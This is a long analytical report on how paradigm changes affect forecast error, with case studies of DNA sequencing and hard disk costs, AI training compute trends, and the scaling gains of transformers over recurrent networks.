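To measure how much a paradigm change adds to forecast error, researchers would compare hindcasts that span an independently dated transition with hindcasts of the same horizon that do not. They would also have to divide each error by the size expected from the volatility known when the forecast would have been made.

Hindcasts made soon after a transition should be grouped separately, because the forecaster has fitted the trend to data that include the break. *SynForecast* (2026) measured the effect of such breaks by generating 300 artificial monthly series, adding one level shift to a copy of each, and forecasting the last 18 months of both versions. A neural network that used only the latest 18 observations did much worse when the shift fell among them, but was almost unaffected by earlier shifts. A smoothing method that fitted the whole history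 lost a little accuracy from any shift at least six months old. Real technologies have no copies without the break, so a study of them has to rely on matching.

A rough calculation for ten-year transistor forecasts suggests that the test would usually detect a slope change of 0.2 with ten transitions in different technologies. It would need fifty or more transitions to detect a change of 0.1.

No published study seems to have made this comparison. Farmer and Lafond pooled their errors, and so does *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* Tsai and colleagues searched for studies that tested technology forecasts on held-out data and narrowed 5,498 search results to 25. They classified the studies by technology, method and data source, and most of the tests they describe split the data at a convenient date. One study of American fighter jets, for example, used aircraft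 from 1944 to 1960 to predict those of 1961 to 1982. A study that splits errors by transition may exist in the literature of a particular industry, but the evidence found so far consists of individual cases.

### DNA sequencing

Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked costs at the sequencing centres it funds. Until October 2007 the centres used the Sanger method, which reads one DNA fragment at a time in each of a machine's thin tubes. From January 2008 the figures cover second-generation machines, which read huge numbers of fragments at once.

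In the institute's series, a human-sized genome cost about $61 million to sequence in September 2002, $7.1 million in October 2007 and $7,700 in October 2011. The series ends in 2022 at $525, according to DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs*.

Over the five years before October 2007, cost fell by 0.43 log units a year. Extending that trend gives $1.3 million for October 2011, about 165 times the actual cost, which is a log error of −5.1. The yearly changes before 2007 had been steady, with a volatility of 0.20, so the ordinary error after four years would have been about 0.54. The actual error was more than nine times as large.

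Extending the same slope to 2022, however, would have given a forecast of about $13,000, too high by a factor of only 26. The error shrank because cost fell by only about 0.25 a year after 2011, more slowly than before the new machines arrived. Over the longer period, the transition looks like a one-time drop in cost that took four years, so a forecaster who treated it in 2011 as a lasting change of slope would have been badly wrong.

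A forecaster in October 2011 who relied on the latest five years would have made that mistake. The slope over those years was 1.44, which implies a genome would cost less than a cent by 2022. The actual cost was about 300,000 times higher. In this case, extrapolating from just after the transition was far less accurate than extrapolating across it.

The size of the break also depends on the measure. Second-generation machines read shorter fragments, so laboratories have to read each part of the genome more often to piece it together. NHGRI assumes an average of six readings for the Sanger method and 30 for the new machines with the shortest fragments. The cost of reading a million bases (the letters of DNA) therefore fell five times as far as the cost of a genome, and a 2007 forecast of the cost per million bases would have been wrong by a factor of about 800 in 2011. NHGRI's figures since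 2008 also assume that laboratories have a finished human genome to use as a guide. Sequencing a species for the first time requires more readings, so its cost fell less.

### Hard disks

Hard disks later improved more slowly than their trend implied, even without a paradigm change. The log of their cost fell by 0.58 a year over the 20 years in Farmer and Lafond's data, with a volatility of 0.32. Backblaze, a storage company that has bought about 265,000 drives, reports in *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte* that it paid 11.4 cents per gigabyte in 2009, 3.3 cents in 2017 and 1.4 cents in November 2022.

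A forecast that extended the slope of 0.58 from the start of 2009 would have been too low by a factor of about 50 by the end of 2017 and nearly 400 by November 2022. The Thai floods of 2011 kept prices high into 2013, but they cannot explain an error that was still growing a decade later. Cost fell by only about 0.15 a year over the whole period, a difference in slope of 0.43 a year, which is more than twice the difference in the transistor example.

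All the drives Backblaze bought used the same recording method. Their makers fitted more disks into each case, packed data more densely and filled the cases with helium. The Register (2014) attributed the slowdown to the growing difficulty and expense of packing more bits onto each disk. In a fair test, this hindcast would belong to the group with no transition.

Experts inside the industry also missed the slowdown. A Hitachi planning chief expected density to triple from 400 billion bits per square inch to 1,200 billion by 2011 or 2012 (The Register, *HDD data density to hit 2.4Tb/in² 'by 2014'*, 2009). Advanced Television's *Hard drive densities doubling by 2016* (2012) estimated 780 billion for 2012. Kryder and Kim's *After Hard Drives* (2009) projected disks forward to 2020 to see whether any rival could replace them. Mark Kryder, a former chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate,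 expected a small drive with two disks to hold more than 40 terabytes by then. According to The Register, such drives typically held half a terabyte per disk in 2014, a fortieth of what the forecast required for 2020.

A longer record would have justified a more cautious forecast. Under Kryder's law, density grows at a rate of about 0.64 a year. Sood and colleagues fitted a rate of only 0.31 to magnetic storage since 1937, so the growth people had come to expect was unusually fast even for disks.

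Forecasters can also overreact to a slowdown. In 2017 Backblaze announced that the cost per gigabyte could not fall much further, and over the next five years it fell by more than half.

The price trend has since reversed. Huxiu's *被看衰的HDD，凭什么成了AI 的“数据终点站”？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that the average price per gigabyte rose 14% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Shanklin's *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (2026) reported in September that demand from data centres had doubled drive prices. Yet Seagate's cost per terabyte fell by about 15% in its 2026 financial year, according to Huxiu. Forecasts of production costs and of the prices buyers pay would therefore differ greatly in accuracy for 2026.

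### The errors on a common scale

The next table divides each error by the error expected from the volatility before the forecast date. For hard disks, it uses the slope and volatility of Farmer and Lafond's whole record, which a forecaster in 2009 might not have had in full.

| Hindcast | Transition in between? | Absolute log error | Ordinary scale | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing, 2007 to 2011 | Yes | 5.1 | 0.54 | 9.4 |
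| DNA sequencing, 2007 to 2022 | Yes | 3.2 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| DNA sequencing, 2011 to 2022 | No | 12.6 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| Hard disks, 2009 to 2017 | No | 4.0 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Hard disks, 2009 to 2022 | No | 6.0 | 1.6 | 3.8 |

The largest error comes from the 2011 forecast of sequencing costs, which did not cross a transition. But the forecaster's data were so erratic that an enormous error was to be expected, and the ratio is only 2.2. The 2007 forecaster had steady data, which gave no warning of a large error.

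Measuring volatility over a period that includes a transition can hide the transition's effect on forecast error. DNA sequencing has a volatility of 0.83 over its whole record, four times the figure before 2007, mostly because of the transition. Dividing the 2007 forecaster's error by a scale based on 0.83 instead of the pre-2007 figure would reduce the ratio from 9.4 to 2.3.

These ratios cannot be used to estimate the average effect of a paradigm change, because both technologies were chosen for their broken trends. They do show that a paradigm change can produce an extreme forecast error, and that a trend can also break badly without a paradigm change. In the computing hindcasts, too, the forecast that extended into the slowdown after 2005 had a larger error than the forecasts that spanned the arrival of the transistor.

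### Models that expect steps

Sood and colleagues designed a forecasting model, called Step And Wait, that allows for sudden gains. It predicts how large a technology's next improvement will be and how long it will take to arrive. Each prediction combines the technology's own history with the typical pattern in other technologies, so the model can forecast even a technology with no history.

Of the models of irregular steps, this one did best in their five-year test. When they added information such as the technology's age and the number of competing technologies, its median error fell from 0.20 to 0.13, and the exponential model's fell from 0.45 to 0.30.

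Step And Wait was the most accurate model for only 10 of the 25 technologies. Fibre optics improved in steps that averaged 2.19 in natural logarithms, or about ninefold, and came every 1.9 years on average. The researchers could not predict from the average wait when the next step would come, and a forecast that expects a step too early is wrong by a factor of about nine until the step arrives. In the test, Step And Wait had an error of 1.21 for fibre optics, compared with 0.77 for the exponential model.

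The model also follows each technology separately. It can predict the next improvement in cathode ray tubes and in liquid crystal displays, but the test did not measure how well it predicts screen resolution when buyers switch from one to the other. Its success is evidence that progress within a technology is uneven, but we can infer little from it about forecasts across a paradigm change.

### Are fast-improving technologies harder to predict?

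In Farmer and Lafond's data, volatility (K) rises with the rate of improvement (μ), as K = 0.02 + 0.76 × |μ|. They had no prior reason to expect this, but suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations.

Sood and colleagues' results show a similar pattern in different technologies, measured by performance instead of cost. The exponential model's median error was 0.09 for the nine of their 25 technologies that improved by no more than 0.10 a year, and about 0.43 for the other 16.

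The exact relation between rate of improvement and volatility is less certain than it looks. DNA sequencing is both the fastest-improving and the most volatile of the 53 technologies, but one paradigm change put it there. Before 2008 it was improving by 0.43 a year with a volatility of only 0.20, well below the line. Farmer and Lafond's selection of technologies may also have strengthened the relation by removing slowly improving but volatile ones such as Brazilian ethanol, which has a volatility of 0.22.

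If the relation holds, forecasts for faster-improving technologies miss the level by much more but come closer to the date at which the technology reaches a given level. For a technology that improves by 0.05 a year, a ten-year forecast based on five yearly changes has an ordinary error of 0.32, which is more than six years of progress. For one that improves by 0.50 a year, the error is 2.2, or about four and a half years of progress.

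METR's original time-horizon trend, at 1.19 a year, lies outside the range of the 53 technologies, so applying the relation to AI is itself an extrapolation. The straight-line formula gives a volatility of 0.92, while the curve Farmer and Lafond fitted on logarithmic scales gives 0.57. The trend implies 36-fold growth over three years. If it is estimated from five yearly changes, the typical error in that forecast is a factor of between 3.5 and 7.6, equivalent to being one to two years early or late.

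If the shorter doubling time of 2025 lasted, it would multiply the forecast for the same three years by about 7.5. That is at or just beyond the ordinary error for a technology improving this fast, so a real change of slope might be hard to distinguish from that error. Varying the doubling time within the 95% range given by Kwa and colleagues would change a three-year forecast much less, by at most a factor of 2.7.

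## Extrapolating AI training compute

Training compute has two advantages over the time horizon as a quantity to extrapolate. A FLOP is the same operation in any kind of model, and the record goes back to the 1950s, so it includes a paradigm change and several changes in growth rate that happened without one. The main weakness of the compute data is that almost every figure is an estimate.

### Estimating the compute of a training run

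Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods. One is to count operations. In each training step the network processes a batch of examples (the forward pass) and then works out how to adjust its parameters (the backward pass), which takes about twice as many operations. In a dense model each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition on the forward pass, so

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples.

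For language models the examples are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In sparse models only the active parameters count.

The first transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, needed about 3.1 × 10⁸ operations per token for a forward pass. Its developers trained it for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, so training took about 3 × 3.1 × 10⁸ × 25,000 × 300,000 = 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), better known as "AI and Compute", estimates 7.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the same model.

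The other method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and their utilisation (the share of peak speed they reach in practice). AlexNet's developers trained it on two graphics processors for five to six days. At 1.58 trillion operations per second each and an assumed utilisation of 33%, the estimate is 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Counting operations instead gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

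Estimates of training compute are much less certain when developers keep the details secret. Epoch AI's 90% ranges extend a factor of three either way for its best-documented figures and a factor of 31 for its most speculative ones, including GPT-4's. If compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of three equals about eight months of growth and a factor of 31 about two years. For some recent models, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. It warns against using those estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, because the reasoning would be circular.

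### A forecast from 2018

OpenAI estimated the compute used to train well-known AI systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, in late 2017. Compute rose 300,000-fold over that period, doubling every 3.4 months, or more than tenfold a year. OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years if companies had enough economic incentive. The largest runs used hardware worth less than $10 million, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware, so absolute limits were far away.

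We can test this trend on GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in late May 2020. It came 31 months, or 9.1 doublings, after AlphaGo Zero, so the trend implies 560-fold growth, to about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, according to an estimate cited in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022). The forecast was too high by a factor of about 370, a log error of −5.9. The first model that Epoch AI estimates at more than 10²⁶ FLOP is xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, so training compute reached the forecast level almost five years late.

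Training costs explain part of the error. Sevilla and colleagues give rough costs of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3. At GPT-3's cost per operation, a training run large enough to match OpenAI's trend in 2020 would have cost about $1.7 billion. The world had enough money for such a run, but no company yet had a reason to fund one.

The choice of endpoint explains another part, because an unusually high last data point greatly distorts a forecast that starts from the latest value. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* reports that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used more than ten times as much compute as any earlier model, and its dataset includes no later game-playing program. Within a year, a successor, AlphaZero, reached the same level with an eighth of the compute, according to an estimate in OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*.

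Growth in training compute did not slow for ordinary models. Sevilla and colleagues found that, excluding the largest models, training compute doubled every 4.5 months between AlexNet and AlphaZero and every 4.2 months from then until early 2022. By then, the record for training compute had passed from game-playing programs to language models, but both were deep neural networks, so the failed extrapolation is weak evidence of how much error a paradigm change adds.

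### From three eras to one bend

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone models from 1952 to 2022 and fitted separate lines to three groups.

| Period | Models | Doubling time, months (95% range) | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | All | 21.3 (17.0–29.3) | 1.5 |
| 2010–2022 | Regular scale | 5.7 (4.3–9.0) | 4.3 |
| Late 2015–2022 | Large scale | 9.9 (7.7–17.1) | 2.3 |

The acceleration around 2010 came with deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 partly because, by then, researchers were commonly using graphics processors to train large models, a few deep networks were matching the best older methods, and speech recognition was starting to switch to deep learning. Using 2012, the year of AlexNet, hardly changes the slopes of the trends.

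The evidence for a separate large-scale group is weaker. The researchers picked its members by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their selection. They preferred two trends to one because a single trend did not fit the years after 2017, and because companies seemed to be spending far more on their flagship projects than before. But the group had only 16 models, and the researchers cautioned that its slower growth might be noise.

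Later data suggest that the slow growth was temporary. The trend line for large-scale models stood at about 8 × 10²³ FLOP in early 2022. Extending it at the same rate to December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra, gives 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* (2024) puts Gemini Ultra at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 13 times as much. Extending the line at the faster regular-scale rate would still have given an estimate too low by a factor of four.

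With three times as many estimates, Epoch AI dropped the large-scale group and defined frontier models as those among the ten largest when released. Their training compute grew 5.3-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, slowing to 4.2-fold a year after about 2018. The slowdown could have begun any time from late 2016 to mid-2019. The 4.2-fold rate excludes two game-playing programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Including them lowers it to 3.3-fold, which halves a three-year forecast.

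Epoch AI also tested its growth rates on the past. Growth of four- to fivefold a year from GPT-3 gives 4 to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for December 2023, close to the estimate for Gemini Ultra. That rate, however, comes from data that include the years being forecast. Data from before GPT-3 would have given annual growth of 3.2-fold for notable models or 6.9-fold for frontier models, which lead to forecasts of about 1.8 × 10²⁵ and 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The Gemini Ultra estimate falls within this range, but a forecaster in 2020 would have had to choose between two rates whose forecasts differ by a factor of 15.

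### Training runs and chips in 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's overview of its research gives a 90% range of four- to sixfold.

The growth rate published in 2024 can now be tested against later data. Extrapolating from Gemini Ultra at four- to fivefold growth a year gives training compute of 4.5 to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the forecast was very accurate over a period that included the arrival of reasoning models.

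But the choice of target date makes the extrapolation look more accurate than it is. In September 2026, Epoch AI's overview still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, while the same extrapolation to that month gives 4.5 to 8 times as much compute as Grok 4 used. Perhaps nobody has trained a much larger model, or perhaps developers have done so without publishing enough for an estimate. The average growth rate since 2020 doesn't show which of these happened.

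Chip sales provide clearer evidence. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the success of ChatGPT, it grew about sixfold. A forecast that extended the 2023 rate to mid-2026 would have been about nine times too high, even though no new kind of chip had replaced the old one. The data show signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but these are not statistically significant, and Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next generation of chips, Rubin.

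These chip figures measure additions to the world's stock. The stock can keep growing faster than sales for a while after sales slow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 while new installations grew 2.7-fold.

Training runs have grown faster than the chip supply partly because the leading developers have taken a growing share of it. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025. The leading developers' share cannot grow indefinitely. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute that year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so taking over all the rest would multiply their compute by three to five. If training runs grow fivefold a year and chip supply grows 2.5-fold, that one-time gain covers the difference for about two years.

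Longer training runs have also contributed to the growth in compute. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. It doesn't expect runs longer than about nine months to be worthwhile, and the trend reaches that length around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth in compute would fall to 3.6-fold, and compute after three years would be lower by a factor of 2.7. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

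### What the final training run leaves out

When developers put most of their effort into one long run of next-word prediction, that run's compute was a reasonable measure of the total they used on the model. It now leaves out more of that total. Reinforcement learning uses compute to generate many attempts at each task, even if the developer discards most of them. Synthetic data, which is training text written by another model, takes compute to generate before the run begins. Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer.

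How much of this appears in the training figure depends on accounting rules. Most of AlphaGo Zero's training compute went into the simulated games that generated its data, and the estimates include it. The formula for dense models counts only the examples a model trains on, so it omits the compute a second model used to write them. Epoch AI also records fine-tuning separately from the main total. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model in a distinct phase, so reinforcement learning could be counted in either figure, depending on how the developer describes it.

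Published estimates of how AI companies split their compute are coarse. *Epoch AI's Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to neither inference (running finished models) nor training runs. Much of that compute probably went to experiments. Josh You of Epoch AI says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that companies use a lot of their compute to find out which training recipes work best. Grok 4 illustrates why they might test recipes before paying for a huge run. It was trained on more data than any earlier model, but assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

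A rough calculation shows that a final training run can use a small fraction of a developer's total compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, 17 times as much as two years earlier. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 35% utilisation, 1.7 million H100s would take about ten days to perform as many operations as Grok 4's whole training run.

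Compute for the final training run can therefore grow at a different rate from the developer's total compute. If the total quadruples in a year while the final run's share falls from 20% to 10%, the run's compute only doubles. A forecaster who sees only that figure will conclude that scaling has slowed, when the developer has shifted compute to other uses.

Compute for reinforcement learning started from a small base, and its early growth rate cannot last. Epoch AI reports that in early 2025, developers including OpenAI and Anthropic expected to be able to keep up their pace of scaling it for only one or two more years before reaching the limits of their infrastructure. If reinforcement learning used a tenth of a developer's compute and grew tenfold a year while the total quadrupled, it would take up all of the compute after two and a half years. From then on, it could grow no faster than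 the total.

Language models went through a similar catch-up. Training compute for the ten largest grew much faster than for AI models in general until about mid-2020, when they reached the frontier of the whole field. After that, it grew about fivefold a year. Extrapolating the early rate would have overestimated later growth, because the early rate reflected a temporary catch-up.

Inference also needs its own measure. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026), one of Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, estimates how much work the world's AI chips could do running agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. That capacity grew 4.6-fold, while the chips' 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of arithmetic therefore supported nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Chips that run language models have to move large amounts of data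 in and out of memory, which a count of operations doesn't include. A forecast of inference capacity based on FLOP alone would have missed more than a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

### Money, power and chips against paradigm changes

The switch to deep learning changed the slope of training compute more than any later development. A forecaster in 2010 who extended the earlier doubling time of 21.3 months to 2022 would have predicted a 110-fold increase. At the regular-scale pace that followed, compute rose about 40-million-fold. The log error is 12.8, which is more than twice the error for OpenAI's trend, but the forecast also covers a period more than four times as long.

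Deep learning sped up the growth of training compute largely by giving developers a reason to buy more of it. OpenAI attributed the growth after 2012 mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments used little of the compute available, so developers could scale up quickly until about 2018, when further growth required large dedicated clusters. The faster growth may have required both a new technique and unused computing power, but one case is not enough to tell whether each was necessary.

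Since then, the main changes of pace have had more to do with money and supply than with new paradigms. Sevilla and colleagues suggested four explanations for the slow growth of the largest runs between 2016 and 2022, none of them a paradigm change: limited budgets, the chip shortage of 2020–22, the difficulty of spreading one model across many chips, and unpublished models. Reasoning models have so far had a clearer effect on what training compute leaves out than on the growth of the largest known runs.

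Rising spending also accounts for most of the steady growth between the breaks. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a frontier model has risen 3.5-fold a year. Combined with the 49% yearly gain in chip performance per dollar, this implies that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured fivefold, although the two estimates may not cover exactly the same years. Spending contributes about three quarters of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If training budgets stopped rising and chips kept improving at the same rate, compute would grow 3.3-fold over three years instead of 125-fold, so a forecast based on the old trend would be 38 times too high.

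Budgets were still rising in late 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that capital spending by five of the largest technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building.

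Physical limits have affected chip supply too. In 2025 the bottlenecks were advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and high-bandwidth memory, according to Epoch AI. Google DeepMind commissioned Epoch AI to study the outlook to 2030. Epoch AI examined possible bottlenecks in compute, power and data and judged that each could probably be overcome, according to its *Epoch impact report 2025*.

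A forecaster can check an extrapolation for the next year or two against data centres under construction, since one that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In November 2026 the record was the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, at the Colossus 2 site in Memphis. At that pace it would reach six million by January 2028, but Meta's Hyperion is due to have 3.7 million by then.

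## Architecture changes, from recurrent networks to transformers and from dense to sparse models

The performance a network reaches with a given amount of training compute depends partly on its architecture, meaning the arrangement of its parts. Since 2017, language-model developers have replaced recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and keep a running summary, with transformers, which look at all the earlier tokens at once. Many developers later replaced dense transformers with sparse ones, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The move to transformers fits the definition of a paradigm change, because transformers handle context on a different principle. The move to sparse models is a borderline case, because a sparse model is still a transformer.

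### Scaling laws

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, so lower is better. Loss falls in a regular way as developers add parameters (N) and training tokens (D). Researchers describe the pattern with a scaling law, such as

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

E is the loss that remains even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are power laws, so every tenfold increase in N, for example, shrinks A / N^α by the same factor. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses constants from the 2022 Chinchilla study by Hoffmann and colleagues: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Training compute C is about 6ND for a dense model. If a developer balances parameters and data well, the avoidable loss (the part above E) falls in proportion to C^−0.154, so ten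 times the compute removes about 30% of it.

A new architecture can change such a law in three ways. If only the constants A and B fall, the new architecture saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which resembles a level jump on a graph of loss against compute. If the exponents change, the saving grows or shrinks with scale, which resembles a slope change. The law may also need a different form, with variables that the old architecture did not have.

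### The transformer as part of a smooth trend

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) measured progress using existing results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which the avoidable loss also shrinks exponentially with the publication date. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They calculated that algorithmic progress from 2014 to 2023 was worth about 22,000 times as much compute, though they did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000-fold.

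The transformer does not stand out in this trend. Ho and colleagues estimated that it reduced the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 7.2 (95% range 3.3 to 45.7), equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. When they split the data at the start of 2017, progress looked much faster after the split than before it, but the difference was small for every other year they tried.

A smooth trend line is weak evidence of smooth progress, because fitting a line spreads any sudden jump over the whole period. Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that a transformer matched an older translation network with 61 times less compute. If algorithms had improved only once in nine years, by a factor of 61 at the midpoint, a straight line fitted to the logarithm of efficiency would still show efficiency roughly doubling every year.

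### A gain that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues compared the architectures directly by training small models of each, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They trained an LSTM (long short-term memory), the leading type of recurrent network before transformers, along with a modern transformer and an early-style one without four later refinements. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. For each architecture, they fitted the avoidable loss as a constant divided by a power of compute.

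| Architecture | Constant | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Early-style transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The later refinements hardly changed the exponent, but the move from LSTMs to transformers changed it by about a third. To find out how much compute an LSTM needs to match an early-style transformer, we can set their two laws equal. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's grows as

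C^(0.089/0.067 − 1) = C^0.33,

where C is the transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore roughly doubles the transformer's advantage.

In the experiments, the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target loss was lowered. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this advantage to about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. At the 2023 level, which they set at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP for a typical notable model, they attributed a 352-fold gain to the architecture change.

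Another 3.7-fold gain came from a better balance between parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to use most of any additional compute for more parameters. The Chinchilla study found that parameters and data should grow about equally. The benefit of this rebalancing also grows with scale, although it is not a change of architecture. According to the formula Gundlach and colleagues derive, the old advice was almost as efficient as the new at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

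These two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. All the other improvements they counted, including an assumed twofold gain from sparse models, multiply the gain by only 2.6, bringing the total to about 3,360-fold. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same improvements would yield only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

The 7.2-fold and 352-fold estimates of the gain from transformers differ largely because Ho and colleagues assumed that transformers reduce loss by a fixed percentage, and let publication date account for other algorithmic gains. Since developers also used more compute each year, a transformer advantage that grew with compute would have looked like steady progress over time. The researchers also tried versions in which the exponents changed over the years. These predicted held-out results about as well, so they could not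 tell from their data which description was right.

The size of the gain is very uncertain. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% either way, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the result depends on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and far less time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The finding that transformers scale better than LSTMs has more support, because Droppo and Elibol also found this in 2021 for speech modelling.

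### One forecast, three sizes of error

A forecaster in 2017 who knew the LSTM's scaling law exactly and extended it to the compute of 2023 would have predicted an avoidable loss of 1.31. The scaling law for the early-style transformer gives 0.81. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the unavoidable loss for their text at 1.9, so the forecast total would have been 3.21, compared with 2.71 for the transformer.

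| Quantity being forecast | Log error | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | −0.17 | 1.2 |
| Avoidable loss | −0.49 | 1.6 |
| Compute needed for the transformer's loss | −7.2 | about 1,300 |

All three errors are measures of the same missed transition. Loss changes so slowly with compute that a small error in loss means a very large error in compute. A forecaster who looked only at loss could say that the scaling law held fairly well through the switch to transformers, but using it to predict the compute needed for a given performance would have given an answer wrong by three orders of magnitude. The comparison also depends on extrapolated laws, since nobody has trained an LSTM at that scale to check them.

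### What the yearly rates measure

If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about 60% a year even if no one invents a better algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues report yearly growth of 63% over the LSTM for a series of modern sparse transformers. The same series shows no yearly progress when measured against dense transformers, because the researchers assume that sparse models reduce compute by a constant factor of two.

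This can lead forecasters to count the same gain twice. A scaling law fitted to transformers already reflects their steeper exponent. If a forecaster extends that law and then adds algorithmic progress measured against LSTMs, the extra 63% a year inflates the estimate of effective compute by a factor of 4.3 after three years. A forecast should therefore state its reference algorithm and use the same one throughout.

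More recent estimates measure progress in capability instead of loss. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used a capability index to measure how capability rose with compute within three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe. They then used that slope to convert the improvement among leading models that added compute didn't explain into a saving in compute. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold. Most of the uncertainty comes from the slope, which gives a fourfold yearly gain when measured on the Llama 2 models and a 20-fold gain when measured on the Llama 3.1 models.

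The calculation assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. The researchers acknowledged this assumption but had too little data to test it. If the saving grows with compute, the sixfold rate applies to developers who keep training larger models and would be too high for someone whose compute stays fixed.

Epoch AI reviewed published estimates of algorithmic progress in pre-training, whose ranges together run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its best guess, including later training, is about tenfold, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold. Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three sources that imply halving times of six to eight months and argues that they describe different things. For example, one concerns the cost of running a model instead of training it.

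Better data may explain much of the progress between architecture changes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, starting with the recipe for GPT-2. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer recipes reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 3.7 (1.24 a year), and newer data reduced it by a factor of 12 (1.51 a year). All the recipes were for transformers, so the comparison excludes the change from recurrent networks. Patel and Han warn that careful data filtering may matter less for large models, and that many changes to the recipe were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible.

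Data quality may also explain why, as Epoch AI notes, capabilities improved over the year before its review without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent algorithms cannot explain this, because an advantage that grows only with compute would have stayed nearly constant over that period.

### Counting the parameters of a sparse model

Each layer of a transformer usually has a feed-forward part, which processes every token separately. In a sparse model, many or all of the layers instead have a set of feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that chooses which experts process each token. The attention part, which combines information from different tokens, usually remains dense. Such a model has a total parameter count, which includes every expert, and an active count, which includes only the parameters used to process one token.

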